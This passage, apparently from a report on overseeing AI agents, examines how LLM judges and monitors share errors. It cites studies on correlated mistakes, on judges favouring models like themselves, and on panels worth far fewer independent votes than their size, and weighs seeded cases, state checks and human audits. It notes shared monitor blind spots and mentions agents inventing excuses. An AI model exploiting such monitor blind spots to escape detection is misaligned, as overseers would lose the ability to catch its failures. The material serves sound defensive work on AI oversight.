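Adding monitor B catches eight failures that A missed, instead of the 16 it would catch if their misses were independent. If their false alarms correlate to the same degree, B also adds half as many false alarms as it would if they were independent. If each monitor wrongly flags 10% of sound runs, adding B raises the share flagged to 19% when false alarms are independent and to 14.5% when they correlate at 0.5.

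Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

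A judge that makes the same error as the model it checks will mark the wrong answer as right. When researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, that judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem by measuring how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama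 3.1 70B scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of this trend. Capable models may fail only on the hardest questions, where they choose the same tempting wrong answer, but similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and neither measured how often models miss the same problems in agent runs.

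### How much a panel of judges is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

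All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous, and the label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. With the correlation of 0.39, about 10% of failures would get past both monitors in the earlier example.

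Studies disagree on whether a panel beats its best member. In Kohli's tests, the panel was 0.2 percentage points better on one dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points worse on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges checking product data beat every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel may be worth trying, but unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent.

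### The regress argument

The errors of monitors raise a general problem:

1. A monitor makes mistakes, so its deployer needs to know how often.
2. Finding out requires a checker that can tell when the monitor was wrong.
3. The checker also makes mistakes, so its own error rate needs checking.
4. The same is true of the next checker, and the chain never reaches one that is certain to be right.

The argument correctly rules out certainty, but a deployer can still benefit from any checker that catches errors the previous one missed. Three monitors that each independently miss 20% of failures would together miss only 0.8%. The argument is much stronger against a chain of similar judges. If they all share a blind spot that covers 5% of failures, adding more judges cannot bring the miss rate below 5%. The useful replies to the argument therefore bring in evidence from outside the chain.

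**Checks against the state of the system** ultimately rely on a record, such as the payment database. The record must be accurate, and someone must have correctly specified what it should contain. When both conditions hold, the evidence for these checks is good. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, when the strict check disagreed with human annotators, the tool results nearly always supported the check.

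The main weakness of hard evidence is that it misses many errors. *ProofPatch* (2026) looked for mathematical statements in the formal language Lean that did not match their informal originals. On the largest of three sources, evidence from Lean's proof checker was right about 93% of the 69 statements it flagged. Across all sources, though, it found only 8% of the mismatches, while an LLM judge found 87%. When the most reliable proof-checker evidence could overrule the judge, it changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. Similarly, a state check could settle whether a refund is missing but be no help in judging whether an excuse was invented.

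Using different kinds of detector helps if they make different errors, but a new model or prompt may not be different enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes reversed the verdicts of LLM judges and decision models on largely the same prompts (correlation 0.95). However, at least five of the eight decision models were language models with further training, so the two kinds are closely related.

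Combining detectors that use different evidence seems more promising. For example, Dubey's anomaly monitor caught the corrupted tool results that an LLM judge mostly missed. Before relying on such a pair, a deployer should count how many known failures both detectors miss, since this number can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

**Seeded cases** are failures with known answers that a deployer plants among ordinary runs, so no further checker is needed to tell whether the monitor was right. They can also show whether a monitor has got worse after an update. But 50 cases give only a rough estimate of recall. If the monitor catches 45, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

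This method assumes that the monitor treats planted failures like real ones, which it may not. Khullar and colleagues found that self-monitoring often looked sound on fixed examples from other sources but was worse on actions the model had just taken. A test with planted failures therefore has to reproduce the full setup, including which model acts and where the action appears in the conversation.

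**Human audits** can find unexpected failures if reviewers read some unflagged runs as well as flagged ones. They work only if reviewers are more accurate than the monitor, or at least make different errors, which is not always true. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons between answers (a kappa of 0.48), after the study had excluded a third for poor quality. Kohli's human annotators also shared errors, though less than the model judges did. On the same dataset, the people's votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes and the models' to 2.2.

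Even careful reviewers can greatly overestimate a monitor's misses. Suppose they audit 1,000 unflagged runs, of which ten are real failures. If they recognise 80% of failures and wrongly fault 2% of sound runs, they will report about eight real failures and 20 false ones. The audit then puts the share of failures among unflagged runs at 2.8%, when it is really 1%. If the reviewers' error rates are known, the deployer can correct the estimate:

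(reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.028 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 1%.

Measuring those error rates requires cases with known answers, which leads back to the same regress. An easier safeguard is for a second person to read the 28 reported runs without seeing the first verdict. If this reviewer has the same error rates and makes errors independently, they would confirm about six of the eight real failures and fewer than one of the 20 false alarms.

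Reviewers' errors are less likely to be independent when the run itself is misleading, such as when it ends with a convincing but false claim. An outside reference can help. The annotators of *AgentHallu*, who could consult the correct answer, rarely disagreed on the yes-or-no labels. A shop has no correct answer to consult, but it can give its reviewers the order and payment records along with the run.
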